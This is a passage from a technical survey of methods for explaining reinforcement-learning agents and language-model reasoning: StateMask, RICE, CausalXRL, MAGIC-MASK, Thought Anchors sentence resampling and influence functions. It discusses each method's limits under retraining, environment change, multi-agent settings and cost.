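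Cheng and colleagues call this a "warm start". Their Mountain Car agent lacked one, and RICE's critical steps were useless for it. The agent had seen only states in a small range around its starting point, so the ratio is unbounded for states further up the hill.

In the environment with the key, for example, an agent that never takes the key and never pushes the door earns 0. Replacing any single action with a random one leaves the return at 0, so the explanation fails to identify any step as important. The same is probably true of a car stuck in a valley, since one random push of the engine will not get it over the hill.

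Developers cannot check the assumption directly, because $d^{*}$ belongs to a policy they do not have. A practical warning sign is that the agent's return is close to that of random play.

### After the agent changes

StateMask holds the agent's policy fixed while the mask network trains. If developers later retrain the policy, the same mask leads to different actions and returns, so the old scores are not guaranteed to hold. It is safest to train a new mask, or at least to repeat the fidelity test on the new agent before relying on the old mask.

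RICE has this problem within its own procedure, because it chooses critical steps by running the original agent and applying that agent's mask, while the agent in training moves further and further away from both. In the malware task, the difference became very large. Before refinement, the agent added bytes to unused space in a program 4,914 times in 500 test runs and hardly did anything else. After refinement with mixed starts and the exploration bonus, Cheng and colleagues counted this alteration only 6 times. The most common alteration was now adding strings in a new section, which the agent did 2,448 times.

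The refined agent still evaded the detector about twice as often as before. An outdated explanation can evidently be good enough for engineering, because RICE only needs starting states where further training is useful. It would be much less suitable for analysis, because an auditor who used the old mask to describe the refined agent would be explaining behavior that the agent no longer shows.

Retraining an agent may change CausalXRL's causal graph of the environment even though the rules of the game stay the same, because many of the arrows do not come from the rules alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a strategy game one arrow may combine the effects of many simultaneous actions by units on both sides. The arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged units reflects a rule, because barracks produce those units. The negative arrows between blue's ranged and heavy units reflect the agent's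 priorities, and a retrained agent with other priorities might not produce them. The arrow from blue ranged units to red heavy units also depends on how red plays, so a new opponent could change it. The graph does not distinguish these kinds of arrow, so an analyst has to know the game well to tell which ones will last.

### When the environment changes

If random actions could cause harm, developers can only train a mask network in a simulator. An explanation computed in simulated traffic then has to hold on a real road, where other drivers behave differently. If the simulator's lamps always work, a mask network trained there will mark steps 1 and 3 as important, regardless of how many lamps are broken in the real building.

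A causal model can handle such a change if it has the right variables. The equation $L = KW$, where $W$ is 1 if the lamp works, is true in both versions of the environment. Someone who learns that the lamps have failed only has to set $W$ to 0, and the model then correctly predicts a dark lamp and an agent that stands still. A graph with only an arrow from the key to the lamp can't be updated this way because it has no variable for whether the lamp works.

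Recordings from the first version cannot reveal $W$, because it never varies there. Someone who knows that lamps can break has to supply it. This is the strongest reason to involve experts, but relying on them is also a weakness, because a changed environment may include something that no expert thought of. Zhang and colleagues considered methods that discover variables automatically and found that people still have to group, prune and align the results. If a new version of MicroRTS added a unit type, somebody would have to define another variable and refit the graph, which would happen often with hundreds of variables.

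Atrey and colleagues altered Breakout and Amidar and computed new saliency maps after each change. They were therefore testing the conclusions people had drawn from the old maps, not whether the old maps stayed correct. An attribution can stay correct while the agent's behaviour becomes disastrous. In Gozlan and Goldman's traffic-light experiment, SHAP scores could not reveal the blocked lane because they depend only on the policy and its inputs, and the inputs looked normal.

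The main experiments on StateMask, RICE and CausalXRL fit and test each explainer in the same environment. Developers could test whether an explainer holds in a new environment by training a mask network, changing one rule of the game, and comparing the old network's fidelity with that of one trained under the new rule. The difference would show how much fidelity they lose by keeping the old network.

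### Agents trained in other ways

StateMask only observes an agent's states and queries its actions, so it should work regardless of how the agent was trained. RICE's refinement step is more restrictive because it continues training with PPO, which requires a policy network in a suitable form. To try it on a Hopper agent trained with soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, Cheng and colleagues first trained a second network to imitate the agent and then refined that network.

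RICE improved the copy more than the other refinement methods did. Part of the gain may come from the change of algorithm, since further training with soft actor-critic did not improve the agent, while switching to PPO gave it a chance to improve. Using a copy also adds a source of error, because a step that is critical for the copy is critical for the original only if the two behave alike around that step.

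### Teams of agents

When there are several agents, StateMask trains a separate mask for each, which can miss steps that matter only jointly. Suppose two agents stand at a locked door, each holds a key, and one push is enough to open it. If either agent acts randomly, the outcome doesn't change, because the other still opens the door. Both agents' steps therefore get an importance score of 0, even though the team fails if neither pushes.

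In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) extend the approach to teams, aiming to find such jointly critical states. Each agent has a policy and a mask network that outputs a value between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy when this value is above a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, and otherwise acts at random. The agents also share the states in which they have tried random actions, so that their teammates can explore elsewhere. No network takes these shared states as input.

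MAGIC-MASK trains the policies and masks together, so it cannot explain a team that has already been trained. The masks also influence the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

The loss for the masks is also weaker than StateMask's objective. Its central term is the squared difference between the average mask output and the threshold:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[m] - \tau\big)^2$$

A mask that outputs exactly 0.5 at every step makes this term 0 without distinguishing between steps. Other terms, which reward the agents' return and the masks' fidelity, therefore have to make the masks tell steps apart, and the paper describes those terms only briefly.

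Maliha and Hougen tested MAGIC-MASK on Connect 4, DouDizhu, Pong, a driving task and a football task in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. They forced random actions at the steps that each method marked as critical. In the driving task, the reward fell by 15.0% with MAGIC-MASK and by 12.1% with StateMask. In football, it fell by 3.25 with MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 with an earlier method based on counterfactual reasoning about each agent.

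These numbers are weak evidence of higher fidelity. MAGIC-MASK explained different agents from the other methods, and its agents had trained with their masks and earned more reward to begin with. On one measure, the shift in the policy after masking, the four competing methods have identical scores in all four games, which is very unlikely for tasks as different as Pong and a card game. The paper also treats a large fall in reward as a sign of a good explanation, but its text says MAGIC-MASK is better because it has the smallest fall, while its table shows MAGIC-MASK with the largest.

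In the Pong experiment, the agents shared experience, but each played in its own copy of the game. No agent's action could affect another, so the experiment does not test teamwork. Sharing experience seemed to help, since the average reward in the driving task was 15 with sharing and 12.4 without it.

Maliha and Hougen describe the explanations as transferable. In their example, a car that has never met a pedestrian learns from another car that braking matters when it does. This is plausible when the agents have similar policies, but not in general. In a place where the lamp is always dark, a random action at step 3 raises the lamp-reading agent's expected return by 0.5 and lowers the key-reading agent's by 0.5. Both would learn that the step is critical, but the lamp-reading agent would be wrong to protect its current action. The experiments used teams of up to four agents and did not examine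 in any depth teams that mix different kinds of agent or contain opponents.

### Resampling the sentences of a language model

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The return may be a score for the whole answer, or 1 if the answer is correct. A token is usually too small a step for an explanation. A sentence is more convenient, as is a tool call, such as a web search or a file edit, for a model that operates software.

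In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of sentences in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement learning. They picked ten hard mathematics problems that the smaller model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

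To score a sentence $S$, they return to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times, so that it writes another sentence $T$ in that place and goes on to an answer. They discard continuations in which $T$ means much the same as $S$. They then compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S$:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\,\Vert\, p(\text{answer} \mid S)\big)$$

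Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time after $S$ and 40% of the time after a different sentence, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The importance is about 0.75. It would be the same if both answers were wrong, so it measures influence on the answer, not on the return.

This is the same idea as in StateMask, but with a better alternative to compare against, because the replacement is something the model might have written, whereas a random action can be absurd. The filter's drawback is that if 95 of the 100 continuations start with a sentence that means the same as $S$, only five remain for the comparison.

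Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the most influence on the answer. Calculations matter most in an older test, where the model is interrupted after each sentence and must answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues argue that the answer may require a calculation that became inevitable once the model had chosen its plan.

In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each would make 20, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first 0 does not count, so the answer is 19. The model at first reasoned towards 20, and its chance of success fell between sentences 6 and 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. The older test missed this rise because a model that has only just made a plan cannot yet give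 the right answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed in direction with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They consider this substantial for two noisy measures of partly different things, but the two methods could still give a reader rather different pictures. Blocking attention also puts the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, as blurring a frame does to a game-playing agent.

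Resampling has the same weakness as other methods that change one step at a time. A sentence gets a low score if the model would have reached the same idea by another route. Mistakes that the model later corrects may also look harmless. The model solved the tested problems only some of the time, so the findings may not extend to easy problems, where no sentence can change the answer much.

### Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

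Influence functions ask which training examples led to a behaviour. They estimate how the model's parameters would change if one example had less weight, and what this would do to a given output. A standard form is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $z$ the training example, $z'$ the output in question, and $H$ a matrix that describes how the loss curves. With 14 billion parameters, $H$ has about $2 \times 10^{20}$ entries, so any practical method has to approximate the product with its inverse.

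According to the survey by Cheng and colleagues, three studies from 2024 found that influence functions perform poorly on language models. The survey gives three possible reasons: errors in this approximation, fine-tuning that may stop before the parameters settle, and changes in parameters that need not produce matching changes in behaviour. The last would be the most serious, because better computation could not fix it. The survey's conclusion may be too broad, however, since one of the three studies, by Ruis and colleagues, has a positive finding in its title, that procedural knowledge in pretraining drives reasoning in language models.

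### What language-model agents lack

StateMask replaces the agent's action with a random one, which is reasonable in Pong, where there are only six actions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a random one would nearly always be nonsense. The test would then measure how well the model recovers from garbled text rather than which decisions mattered. Sampling alternatives from the model avoids this problem, but the explanation then cannot include alternatives that the model never generates.

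Causal graphs need variables that have a value in every state, such as the number of barracks. Reasoning in words has no such variables. Bogdan and colleagues draw arrows between sentences by measuring how much more often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is present. If the later sentence appears in 90% of continuations with the earlier one and in 30% without it, the arrow has a strength of 0.6. But each graph describes only one solution, because the next solution consists of different sentences. Solutions can be compared only by sorting their sentences into eight categories, such as planning and checking, and another language model assigned those categories.

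A trained mask network can score new episodes of the same agent in a single pass per step, whereas resampling fits no reusable model and has to start again for each solution. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of a 144-sentence solution of about 4,200 tokens generates roughly 30 million tokens, if the average continuation is half as long as the whole solution. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this number by leaving out the sentences after the model had settled on an answer.

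A text is easy to restore because the model can read the same words again, but an agent that uses tools also changes things outside the text. To resample a tool call, researchers have to return every file, database and web page to its earlier condition. They can do this in a copy of a closed system, with extra resources, but they cannot unsend an email or erase a purchase from a live website. In other respects, tool calls suit these methods better than sentences do, because an agent has a limited number of tools and a log records each call by name. *Thought Anchors* covers only mathematical reasoning, so its results do not show whether planning sentences or tool calls determine what such an agent achieves.
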